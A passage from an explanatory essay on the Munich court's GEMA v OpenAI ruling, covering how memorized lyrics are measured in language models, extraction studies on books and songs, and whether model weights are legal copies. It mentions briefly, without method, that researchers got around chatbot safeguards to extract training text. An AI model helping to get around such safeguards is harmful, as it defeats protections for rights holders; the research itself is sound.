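The judges relied expressly on the fact that OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data, although Meese writes that the comparison convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific data. If OpenAI had denied that the lyrics were there, GEMA would have had to prove this first step of the argument as well.

A long match is itself good evidence of training, for the same reasons that make it good evidence of memorization. For shorter passages GEMA would probably have needed more. The judges mentioned two measures, perplexity and entropy, that researchers combine with other methods when they do not know the training data. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

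$$\mathrm{PP} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is about 1.02 if the model gives every token a probability of 98%, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 5%. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the candidates for the next token. It is zero if one candidate is certain and one bit if two are equally likely. Low values for both mean that the model predicts the text with high confidence, but it also does this for proverbs and other stock phrases. A claimant would therefore have to compare the lyric with similar texts that the model was not trained on.

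GEMA could also have asked the court to make OpenAI explain what was in its data. German procedure can require this of a party when only that party knows the facts, under a secondary burden of presentation (*sekundäre Darlegungslast*). OpenAI argued that it had no such duty because it had already fully explained how its models work. The judges did not have to decide the point, so a claimant who faces a denial should expect to argue about it.

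### What a sound test must record

Anyone who wants to repeat GEMA's test for another work should fix the procedure in advance and keep a record of:

- the exact model version, the date, the account and the means of access
- every prompt in full, including any role given to an assistant
- whether web search, uploaded files or memory of earlier chats were active, and the temperature if the tester can set it
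- the number of attempts and every answer, including failures and refusals
- the edition of the work used for comparison
- the results for control works that the model cannot have seen

The record should also include how much of the work ChatGPT reproduced. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the amount of text recovered in long, nearly verbatim runs by the length of the whole book. The same calculation works for a lyric, though the minimum run has to be much shorter. If ChatGPT returned a 25-word chorus from a 200-word lyric and invented the rest, the score would be 12.5%, even if scattered common words in the invented part matched the original.

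Several mistakes can produce a false match. The prompt may contain part of the text, or the chatbot may find it online. An earlier answer can also affect a later one, because the model processes the whole conversation again each time. For "Es schneit", ChatGPT gave the chorus three times in one answer, but the second and third are not independent evidence, since the model could draw on its own earlier words.

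A refusal can wrongly suggest that a model has not memorized a text. *Copyright in Formaldehyde* reports that newer versions of ChatGPT no longer output the nine lyrics, even when asked to translate the passages printed in the judgment. Anyone can read those passages, so the refusal to translate them looks more like a safeguard than a gap in the model's memory. As Lemley and Cooper explain, such safeguards can stop a chatbot from returning a text that the underlying model has memorized. A developer can add one at any time after a complaint, so a claimant should finish testing and save the answers before sending a warning letter.

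## What research shows about memorized text and how it is measured

The Munich judges inferred what GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained from ChatGPT's output, relying on research that goes back to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). In that paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed with OpenAI that the passages were in its training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the recovered text included rare and sensitive content, which a model is unlikely to produce just by predicting ordinary English.

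In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, after getting around its safeguards. They could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a collection of the kind developers train on. Ahmed and colleagues put the longest such passage at slightly over 4,000 characters. The prompts were unrelated to the passages the model produced, so the words had not come from the user. The Munich judges applied the same reasoning to GEMA's plain questions.

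### Why models memorize some texts and not others

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. A text that appears on a thousand websites pushes the model's parameters in the same direction a thousand times. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, for example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only the famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had very likely been trained on copies of these from other sources.

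Song lyrics are especially prone to this effect. *Beyond English* (2025), a study of copyright compliance in several languages, notes that people share and discuss lyrics on social media, forums and dedicated websites, and that rhyme and repeated patterns may influence memorization. *SHIELD* (2024) suggests that a model may be able to memorize a whole lyric because lyrics are short and repetitive. A chorus also repeats within each copy of a lyric, so it usually appears in the training data more often than any verse.

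Larger models generally memorize more, as *ParaPO* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured the effect on *The Great Gatsby* with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model. They could extract 240 sequences from the version with 7 billion parameters, 535 from the one with 13 billion and 4,324 from the one with 70 billion. (The sequences overlap heavily, so these are not separate passages.)

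Model size only partly explains how much a model memorizes. The 2025 book study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of the first Harry Potter book than Llama 1 65B, a model of almost the same size. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia 12B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B on one measure, although both figures were below 0.3% of the book.

The evidence that distinctive wording also causes memorization is weak. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the texts language models memorize are not typically the rare or noisy examples that other neural networks tend to memorize. Distinctive wording matters more as proof of memorization, because if a model returns an unusual sequence of words, it is much harder to argue that the model produced it by predicting ordinary language.

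No one can reliably predict from this research whether a model will memorize a particular song. Lemley and Cooper write that there is still no single answer to when and why memorization happens.

### How researchers measure memorization

The standard test is the strictest form of verbatim extraction and gives a yes-or-no result. It takes 100 tokens from a known training text and gives the model the first 50. The software then generates 50 more by picking the most probable token at each step, and the test succeeds only if they exactly match the rest of the passage.

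The standard test can miss memorized text because it checks only the model's most probable continuation. In one example from the study of near-verbatim extraction, the researchers gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation differed slightly from the book, so the test recorded a failure. But the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts.

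Researchers therefore also calculate the probability of producing a passage. For a passage of $n$ tokens, it is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. Nobody has to generate thousands of answers to find this number. The researcher runs the original text through the model once and reads off the probabilities. This requires more access than a chatbot normally gives, so most of these studies use open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters.

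Near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations with small differences. Cooper and colleagues usually allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens, where one edit replaces, inserts or deletes a token. For the *Gatsby* passage, the continuations within that limit had a combined probability of at least 71.6%, five times that of the exact text. Many of the differences the team saw were in spelling and punctuation, such as a space after a dash.

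The choice of measure greatly affects the result. The same team tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on sequences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles it was trained on. The strict test extracted 0.61% of them. Counting every sequence with a probability of at least 0.1% raised the rate to 1.42%, and allowing five edits as well raised it to 2.57%. A developer and a claimant could quote figures that differ by a factor of four for the same model and texts.

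### The probability of a 25-word chorus

The passage ChatGPT returned from "36 Grad" had 25 words. If a German chorus of this length has about 40 tokens, and every correct token has the same probability, the chance of getting the whole chorus right is that probability raised to the 40th power. The last column of the table allows up to five wrong tokens and assumes, for simplicity, that a mistake does not affect the tokens after it.

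| Probability of each correct token | Whole chorus exactly right | At most five tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 79% |
| 0.1 | $10^{-40}$ | about $4 \times 10^{-30}$ |

The first two rows describe a memorized chorus. Even at a probability of 0.99 per token, about one answer in three contains a mistake. At 0.9, the model reproduces the exact chorus only about once in 68 attempts, but most answers are still recognizable as the song. A tester who accepts only perfect matches will therefore miss much memorized text.

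The bottom row describes a model that is guessing. One in ten may seem too low for a capable model, which can often predict the next word well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a better baseline. It used Llama 3.1 70B to score every 50-token passage in books published after the model's training ended, and removed quotations from older works. The most predictable passage left in each book had a probability between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, an average of 0.29 to 0.38 per token. Even at 0.38, a model would produce a given 40-token chorus with a probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-17}$.

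A rhyming chorus is probably easier to guess than a novel, so these numbers don't directly apply to songs. But the margin is so large that it still supports the judges' view that chance could not explain the longer matches.

### How long a match has to be

The same study shows why short matches are less reliable. It tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Given 50 tokens of context, the model had to continue each passage with the exact original text.

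For continuations of 10 tokens, the test flagged 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.84% of the passages the model supposedly could not have memorized. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. A study of only the training passages would have found ten times as much "memorization" with the shorter test, much of it meaningless.

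Researchers usually require passages of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). By the estimate used above, 50 tokens are about 31 German words. The passages from "Über den Wolken" and "Es schneit" are longer. The one from "36 Grad" is somewhat shorter, and the 15 words from "Männer" are only about 24 tokens.

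The two shorter passages may still have been memorized. The 50-token rule is a convention meant to keep false positives rare, and the Wikipedia test gave the model 50 tokens of context that made the continuation easier to guess, whereas GEMA gave ChatGPT little more than a title. The finding for "36 Grad" still looks sound, though the one for "Männer" is less certain.

*LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) uses a different threshold, 160 characters, borrowed from the German Copyright Service Provider Act. This threshold can help identify passages that may infringe, but it was not designed to distinguish memorization from coincidence. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were among the best performers in the paper's comparison. This is compatible with GEMA's results, because a model that rarely reproduces copyrighted text on average may still have memorized particular famous songs.

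### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 book study started from the gap between averages and individual works. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose half the books at random and the other half deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. At every tenth character in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

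Most models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of two books lay within passages that a model would produce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | Probability of 50% or more |
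|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |

These figures describe short passages, each prompted with a separate piece of the book. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first Harry Potter chapter and generated nearly the whole book. Lemley and Cooper report that the output matched 99.2% of the original, and that most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. When they tried a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim*, the model produced a different story with some of the same character names.

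The team also tested the method on four books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. The Harry Potter result is therefore unlikely to be just skilled imitation.

A court can infer little about whether a model has memorized one work from evidence about another. Proof that a model has memorized *Harry Potter* does not show that it has memorized *Sandman Slim*, even though both were in the training data. GEMA was therefore right to test each of the nine songs separately.

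### Books in commercial chatbots

Open-weight models of this kind lack the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. In January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues published tests of four commercial models, run in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, by giving the model a short passage from a book's opening and asking it to continue. They counted only nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words.

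| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Not to start the extraction |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Not to start the extraction |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. Attempts to extract a novel published in July 2025, which the models are very unlikely to have been trained on, recovered nothing. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table cannot be used to rank them.

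The low figure for GPT-4.1 still represents about 3,200 words. The model may have memorized more, since it stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to continue.

These experiments show what a determined tester can recover, but not how often someone who isn't looking for copyrighted text will receive it. Lemley and Cooper say that researchers have rarely studied how often that happens. GEMA's test falls between these two situations, since its lawyers were looking for the lyrics but asked for them much as a fan might.

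### Song lyrics and German texts

There is less research on lyrics than on books. *Measuring Copyright Risks of Large Language Model via Partial Information Probing* (2024) gave models part of a copyrighted text and compared their answers with the rest using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text reappears in the same order in another. For lyrics, every model tested, including GPT-4o, reached the maximum score of 1 at least once. This shows that full reproduction was possible, but the maximum score doesn't measure how often it happened, and the prompts already contained some of the lyrics.

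*Beyond English* used a method closer to GEMA's test. It asked GPT-4o and six other models for the lyrics of a named song by a named singer, without supplying any of the words. The songs were in English, Chinese, French and Korean, but not German.

A text's language may affect how much of it a model memorizes. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* describes earlier research finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less training data. German is related to English but usually has much less training data, so models might memorize more from German lyrics. This is only a conjecture until someone tests it on German songs, and the exhibits in the Munich case remain some of the most direct evidence available.

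### Disputes about what extraction proves

Researchers disagree about how much some of these studies prove. The sharpest recent dispute is over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that fine-tuning makes commercial models reproduce large parts of copyrighted books. It covered 81 books and three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) and reported that models reproduced 85–90% of some books.

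In September 2026 Cooper argued that these headline figures are invalid. The study counted any match of five consecutive words, far below the usual minimum. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages being tested, so a model could have assembled short matches from words it had just received. And the researchers did not repeat the procedure on books the models had never been trained on. Cooper found 24 cases in which the study reported that a model had memorized 20–51% of a book, although no single answer matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

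Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorized text. But Cooper objects to adding up thousands of fragments and presenting the total as a memorized book. That objection is convincing on the evidence reported, because the study lacks the control that would show how many of the fragments were coincidences.

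The same weakness affects older work. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models memorize a substantial amount of copyrighted text, but *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* lists it among the studies that rely on short matches without such a control. Cooper co-wrote the second paper and most of the recent book studies described here, so much of the strongest evidence, and much of the criticism of weaker evidence, comes from one group of researchers.

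Other researchers argue instead that extraction is unreliable evidence, because models can complete real texts word for word even when those texts were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues answer that these supposedly new texts may have had near-duplicates in the training data. They also reject the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type Shakespeare by accident. They argue that the number of attempts a model needs to produce a text should be compared with the number it needs for similar text it was never trained on.

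Their method distinguishes memorized text from text that anyone could realistically extract. Using a newer book by the same author for comparison, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a tester with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book verbatim, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. The model is so unlikely to produce much of the remaining memorized text that nobody would ever see it in an answer, though it is still far more likely to produce that text than unfamiliar text. A claimant who relies on a chatbot's answers will therefore tend to underestimate how much a model has memorized.

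In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but they deny that successfully extracting a text proves by itself that the model holds a copy. They argue that a PDF reader opens a stored file reliably, while extraction is noisy and depends on what the tester already knows. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from it.

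They also draw a comparison with brain scans. Software can reconstruct an image a person has seen from a brain scan, but it fills the gaps with what it has learned about images in general, so a recognizable result does not prove that the brain contains a copy of the image.

Lemley and Cooper make the stronger argument on the technical question. They reply that the comparison fails because, in extraction, no second system could add the missing content. The model under test generates the text itself, and a properly controlled experiment rules out the prompt as the source.

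Haviv and colleagues argue more convincingly that copyright law has to decide what kind of encoding counts as a copy. They say that an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key is not a copy, even though it contains all the information in the original, because nobody can retrieve the work. By that standard, the ease with which ChatGPT returned the lyrics would count against OpenAI.

Researchers cannot yet locate a memorized text within a model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* describes conflicting findings, with some researchers tracing such text to the attention mechanism and others to the layers that process its results. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build models usually cannot say which parameters encode a particular text. An expert could therefore show a court that a lyric is recoverable from GPT-4o, but not which parameters contain it.

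## Whether a memorized lyric is a copy

The Munich judges held that a model contains a copy of a lyric if training has fixed the lyric in the parameters and a user can get it out again, even if nobody can say which parameters are responsible. GEMA therefore did not have to show where in GPT-4 or GPT-4o a lyric is stored. If the judges are wrong, ChatGPT's answers may still infringe copyright, but the models themselves do not.

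### The two-part test

Neither Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive nor section 16 UrhG fully defines "reproduction", so LG München I applied the test that the Federal Court of Justice had last used in October 2024. Under that test, a copy must be a physical fixation of the work that can make the work perceptible, directly or indirectly.

A singer who performs "Bochum" live lets people hear the words but doesn't fix them in physical form, so the performance is not a copy, though it may infringe a different right. The ashes of a song sheet are physical, but they aren't a copy either, because nobody can read the song from them.

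The judges read the test broadly for several reasons. Article 2 is worded very broadly, and the directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, call for a broad definition. Courts have already treated digitized books, MP3 files and the thumbnails of an image search engine as copies. The Court of Justice has also extended the reproduction right to fragments of a broadcast that exist only briefly in a satellite decoder's memory and on a television screen.

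These cases do not settle the question. The words "in any form" mean that the form of a copy is irrelevant, but a court still has to decide whether there is a copy. In each of the earlier cases, the data came from a particular work and was used to show that work, whereas a language model's parameters are used to produce everything the chatbot writes.

### Why the judges found a fixation

The judges started from technology neutrality, the principle that the law should not treat one technique differently from another. They reasoned that the reproduction right also covers language models because the directive's recitals say that copyright should respond to new forms of exploitation. They thought it irrelevant that a model holds a lyric only as probability values, following a 2024 article by the German copyright lawyer von Welser.

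The judges compared a memorized lyric with an MP3 file. An MP3 encoder discards the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, so the data differs from the original, but the file is still a copy. For the nine lyrics, the judges considered it enough that the model could use statistical information from training to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce them.

The judges borrowed a second comparison from the German scholars Pesch and Böhme to answer the objection that training breaks a lyric up and scatters it across the parameters. An ordinary JPEG file stores a picture block by block, from top to bottom. A progressive JPEG first stores a rough version of the whole picture and then adds detail in several passes, so the data for any one corner lies in many places, but the file still contains the picture.

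They also cited Sesing-Wagenpfeil, another German commentator, who describes training as marking out a path through the model strong enough to describe the protected order of the words. This may be the best argument for the ruling, because copyright protects the lyricist's arrangement of words, and the probability of each next word, given the words before it, is information about that arrangement.

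OpenAI objected that nobody could identify a separate data record for any lyric, but the judges replied that the law does not require one. The scholars Leistner and Antoine had cited decisions of the Court of Justice for such a requirement, including one about the taste of a spreadable cheese. The Court refused to protect the taste because people perceive it subjectively, so nobody can identify it precisely. The Munich judges pointed out that this rule concerns whether something is a work, which is not in doubt for a song lyric, and does not govern what a copy must look like.

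That reading of the cheese case is persuasive, because otherwise a copier could escape liability by storing a work in a disorderly enough way.

Finally, the judges did not decide how memorization works. They said it did not matter whether one speaks of storing and copying or, as OpenAI did, of parameters that reflect what the model has learned. The decisive fact was that the model contained the lyrics in a form that allowed their reproduction. This protects the ruling from later discoveries about how neural networks work. It also means that the finding of fixation depends almost entirely on the output, since the judges had no other evidence of what the parameters contained.

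### Why a chatbot and a screen were enough

Nobody can read a lyric by looking at parameters, but indirect perception with technical aids also meets the test. The Court of Justice has applied this to mobile phone memory cards and the internal memory of MP3 players. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the judges said the aids were the chatbot, a device with a screen and simple prompts.

A prompt is an unusual aid because it has to lead the chatbot to the right text, whereas an MP3 player needs only the song's file. The judges did not discuss this difference. It matters little if the prompt contains only a title, but would matter more if the user had to supply half the lyric.

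The judges wrote that there can be a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Pesch and Böhme support this view, and the judges noted that Raue, in a leading commentary on the Copyright Act, disagrees. The result would have been the same on Raue's view, because GEMA's lawyers needed only plain questions to get the lyrics. The disagreement would decide a case about text that researchers can detect in a model but ordinary users never see.

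OpenAI also argued that a copy must allow repeated perception, because section 16(2) UrhG mentions devices for the "repeatable" playback of images and sounds. The judges explained that parliament added this provision in 1965 to extend the right to new technology, by making clear that records, tapes and films are copies. Article 2 contains no such condition, and the judges thought GEMA's further queries would have satisfied it anyway.

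### OpenAI's case

OpenAI argued that a model stores no particular training text. Training on "Atemlos" slightly changes a vast number of parameters, and training on other texts changes them again. The final values reflect the entire training set and how words relate to one another across human language. On this account, no group of parameters belongs to "Atemlos", and the model has no stored text to look up when somebody asks for the song.

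OpenAI added that the parameters do not contain probabilities, which arise only when the software processes a prompt, so the user's words always help determine the result. The software then generates the answer one token at a time, and OpenAI cannot know the text until it is finished. OpenAI therefore described each answer as independent and original machine-generated text.

This argument is strong, because the ability to produce a text cannot be enough to make something a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper give the example of Microsoft Word, which contains everything necessary to produce all seven Harry Potter novels. Nobody would say that the novels are in Word, since a user would have to type them in first. The digits of pi raise the same problem, because they may contain every possible sequence.

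Lemley and Cooper suggest judging whether a model contains a copy of a work by how much information someone must supply to retrieve it. A computer's filing system needs only a file name, whereas Microsoft Word produces a novel only if someone types all of it. By this measure, ChatGPT behaved much more like a filing system than like Word for the longer passages in GEMA's test, because the lawyers supplied a title and received a chorus.

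The point about probabilities is weaker. An MP3 file contains no sound until a player decodes it, but it is still a copy. GEMA argued that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that always assigns the same probabilities to the same input. OpenAI replied that it keeps adjusting the parameters after the main training phase. But the parameters are fixed whenever the model answers a question, and a document does not stop being a copy because its owner sometimes edits it.

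OpenAI also told the court that it could not completely prevent a model from generating training texts, because nobody can undo the training or make a model "unlearn" a particular text. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that no particular text is in the model, because there would be nothing to unlearn if training on "Atemlos" had left nothing specific behind.

### How far the compression comparison holds

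Compression is more than a metaphor here. Lemley and Cooper explain that a language model, combined with a suitable coding method, is a lossless compression program: it can shorten a text and restore it exactly. The better the model predicts the text, the less extra information is necessary. For a passage of $n$ tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the number of bits is about

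$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i$$

A chorus of 25 words, or about 40 tokens, has perhaps 130 characters, which take up 1,040 bits as plain text. A sender and a recipient who have the same model can transmit it in fewer bits. If the model has never seen the song and gives each correct token a probability of 38%, which is high for unfamiliar text, the sender needs to transmit only 56 bits. If the model has memorized the chorus and gives each correct token a probability of 99%, the sender needs less than one bit.

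Both sides can find support in these numbers. The drop from 56 bits to less than one is specific to the song, and the missing information must be in the parameters because it could not be anywhere else. But the much larger drop, from 1,040 bits to 56, comes from the model's general knowledge of the language, which no songwriter owns. OpenAI was right that most of what a model uses to produce a lyric comes from the training set as a whole, but the model can still contain some of the lyric itself.

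The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files fails in several ways. An MP3 encoder preserves every song it receives, while training preserves very few texts in full. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, described squeezing 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters. A file that small cannot hold copies of all the images, though it may still contain some of them in detail.

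The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann refined this comparison in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), which the Munich judges cited on the factual question of memorization. According to the article, a model compresses most of its training data with heavy losses but keeps exactly memorized passages without any loss. A court therefore cannot tell from how language models work in general whether a particular lyric is in one of them.

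The progressive JPEG is also an imperfect comparison because its scattered data all belongs to one picture, while a model's parameters serve millions of texts at once. An archive that compresses thousands of documents together and stores their common phrases only once is a closer comparison. Much of its data belongs to no single document, but the archive still contains the documents. Unlike a language model, though, it has an index of its contents.

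An MP3 file also produces the same sound each time, while ChatGPT may give the right chorus in one answer and a wrong one in the next. The model's parameters stay the same between answers, and the variation comes from how the software draws tokens. OpenAI said that the models behind ChatGPT had no setting that always selects the most probable token, because this could trap them in repetitive loops. But the judgment lists among the undisputed facts such a setting, a temperature of 0, for advanced users of the programming interface.

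Most of these differences are irrelevant to the German test, which does not depend on whether somebody intended to preserve a work or whether its data is separate from other data. Reliability is harder to dismiss. GEMA argued that a "certain probability" of making the work perceptible should be enough, and the judges referred to "statistically probable" token sequences, without either specifying a number. A lyric that appears in nine answers out of ten is easy to call perceptible, but the judgment gives very little guidance on a passage that appears once in 100,000.

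### Whether weights can be copies: the scholarly dispute

German scholars recognized early that a model might reproduce its training data in the legal sense; the judges cite a 2019 article by Wandtke. The judges thought later writers disagreed partly because some were writing about the temporary copies a developer makes to prepare training data, and others about text that remains in the finished model.

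Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a text is itself a copy in the sense of copyright law. By "memorized", they mean that someone can reconstruct from the model a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of the text. The U.S. Copyright Office has taken a similar view, reasoning that a model's weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is fixed too.

In a later article with Lemley, Cooper is more cautious about the legal conclusion. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work can be extracted with relatively little effort. On that approach, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

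The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a passage appears once in a thousand attempts with the same prompt. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to an enormous decision tree in which every token opens new branches. The other 999 answers did not exist in the model before someone prompted it, so it seems odd to say that the matching one did. Lemley and Cooper conclude that such a model contains the ingredients for the work but no copy of it.

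They also give the best reply to their own argument, which is that training has made the memorized passage vastly more likely than the other answers. The passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000, while each of the others has a probability of perhaps 1 in 100 million. Sometimes the passage is the most probable answer, and then a search for the most probable answer will find it every time. It is hard to see this as a mere collection of ingredients, because the order of the words, which is what copyright protects, is already in the weights.

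A requirement of reasonable effort still makes sense for practical reasons, and German law could accommodate it. Under Raue's reading, a court could accept that the weights fix a barely retrievable passage but deny that they make it perceptible. American law makes this harder because its definition of a copy also covers a fixation from which a machine can reproduce the work, even if no person ever perceives it. Lemley and Cooper would like Congress to delete "reproduced" from the definition.

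Haviv and colleagues want courts to focus on what a model produces. They compare a memorized text with a deleted file that an expert can reconstruct from a hard drive using prior knowledge and special techniques. They argue that extraction shows only that someone could make a copy with deliberate additional effort. They rely on American decisions that require a deliberate act by the person who makes the copy. In one, about a cable company's remote recording service, the court held that subscribers made the copies by choosing which programs to record.

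This argument applies better to ChatGPT's answers than to its weights. A user's request may help create a copy on the screen, but OpenAI trained the models before any user asked for a song. Haviv and colleagues also write mainly about American law and do not claim that their analysis applies elsewhere. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with their policy but doubt that it reflects current American law. Courts there protect unpublished letters, for example, so copyright does not depend on whether anyone has communicated the work to the public.

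Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, takes a middle position on the blog TechnoLlama. He finds it useful that the Munich judges confirmed that the ordinary reproduction right can apply inside a model, and he accepts that this case involved a reproduction, if only a minimal one. But he objects to describing the weights as storage. He also points out that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorization. He would judge infringement by the output because it is the only evidence of what a model has memorized.

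That last step confuses evidence of infringement with the infringement itself. If a model contains a copy, it does so before anyone types a question, and a filter that later blocks the answer does not remove it. Guadamuz has a stronger point in calling the output "underwhelming", although for most of the songs the passages were long enough and the questions simple enough to meet even Lemley and Cooper's stricter standard. The 15 words from "Männer" are much weaker evidence that the model contained a copy of the song.

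The Court of Justice could resolve the dispute for the whole EU. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the Court's advisers suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini. Such opinions do not bind the Court, and liability for an answer would not by itself establish that the model contains a copy.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

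On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite result. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

The judge was answering a different question, whether there was secondary infringement under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Getty had originally complained about the training and the output as well. By the trial it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, and it abandoned those claims. Sections 22 and 23 are aimed at people who import, possess or deal in infringing copies that someone else has made, such as a trader in pirated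 DVDs. The defendant must know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

Under section 27 of the Act, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on this rule, arguing that Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model's weights in the United Kingdom (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On Getty's reading, an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of the work (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette), so Getty did not have to show that its photographs were in the weights.

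The judge accepted that something intangible, like software, can be an "article" under the Act. But she held that a model cannot be an infringing copy if it does not store or reproduce any of the works and has never done so. Lemley and Cooper quote a passage of the judgment which explains that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the parameters.

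The evidence was therefore very different from GEMA's side-by-side comparison of lyrics and answers. Getty did get Stable Diffusion to generate its trade mark, but according to Haviv and colleagues, its prompts copied the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. A trade mark in a generated picture also does not show that the model contains any particular photograph.

Because of these differences, both judgments could be right. A model may contain a famous chorus that appeared on thousands of websites but not a photograph that appeared only once among billions of others in its training data. But the courts attached different importance to storage. The Munich court considered the word irrelevant as long as the lyric was recoverable. English law expressly defines copying to include storing a work by electronic means, so an English claimant with evidence like GEMA's would probably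 have to argue that a recoverable text is a stored one. The High Court's decision does not rule out this argument.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law and said the appeal had a real prospect of success. Getty was due to present its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court will consider whether an infringing copy has to contain the work at all, but it is unlikely to decide how an English court should treat a model that has demonstrably memorized a work.

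### Downloading and hosting a model

If the Munich judges are right, anyone who copies a model's weights also copies every lyric the model has memorized, even if nobody ever asks for them. A company that downloads an open-weight model to its own server would need permission from the lyricists or an exception that covers the copy.

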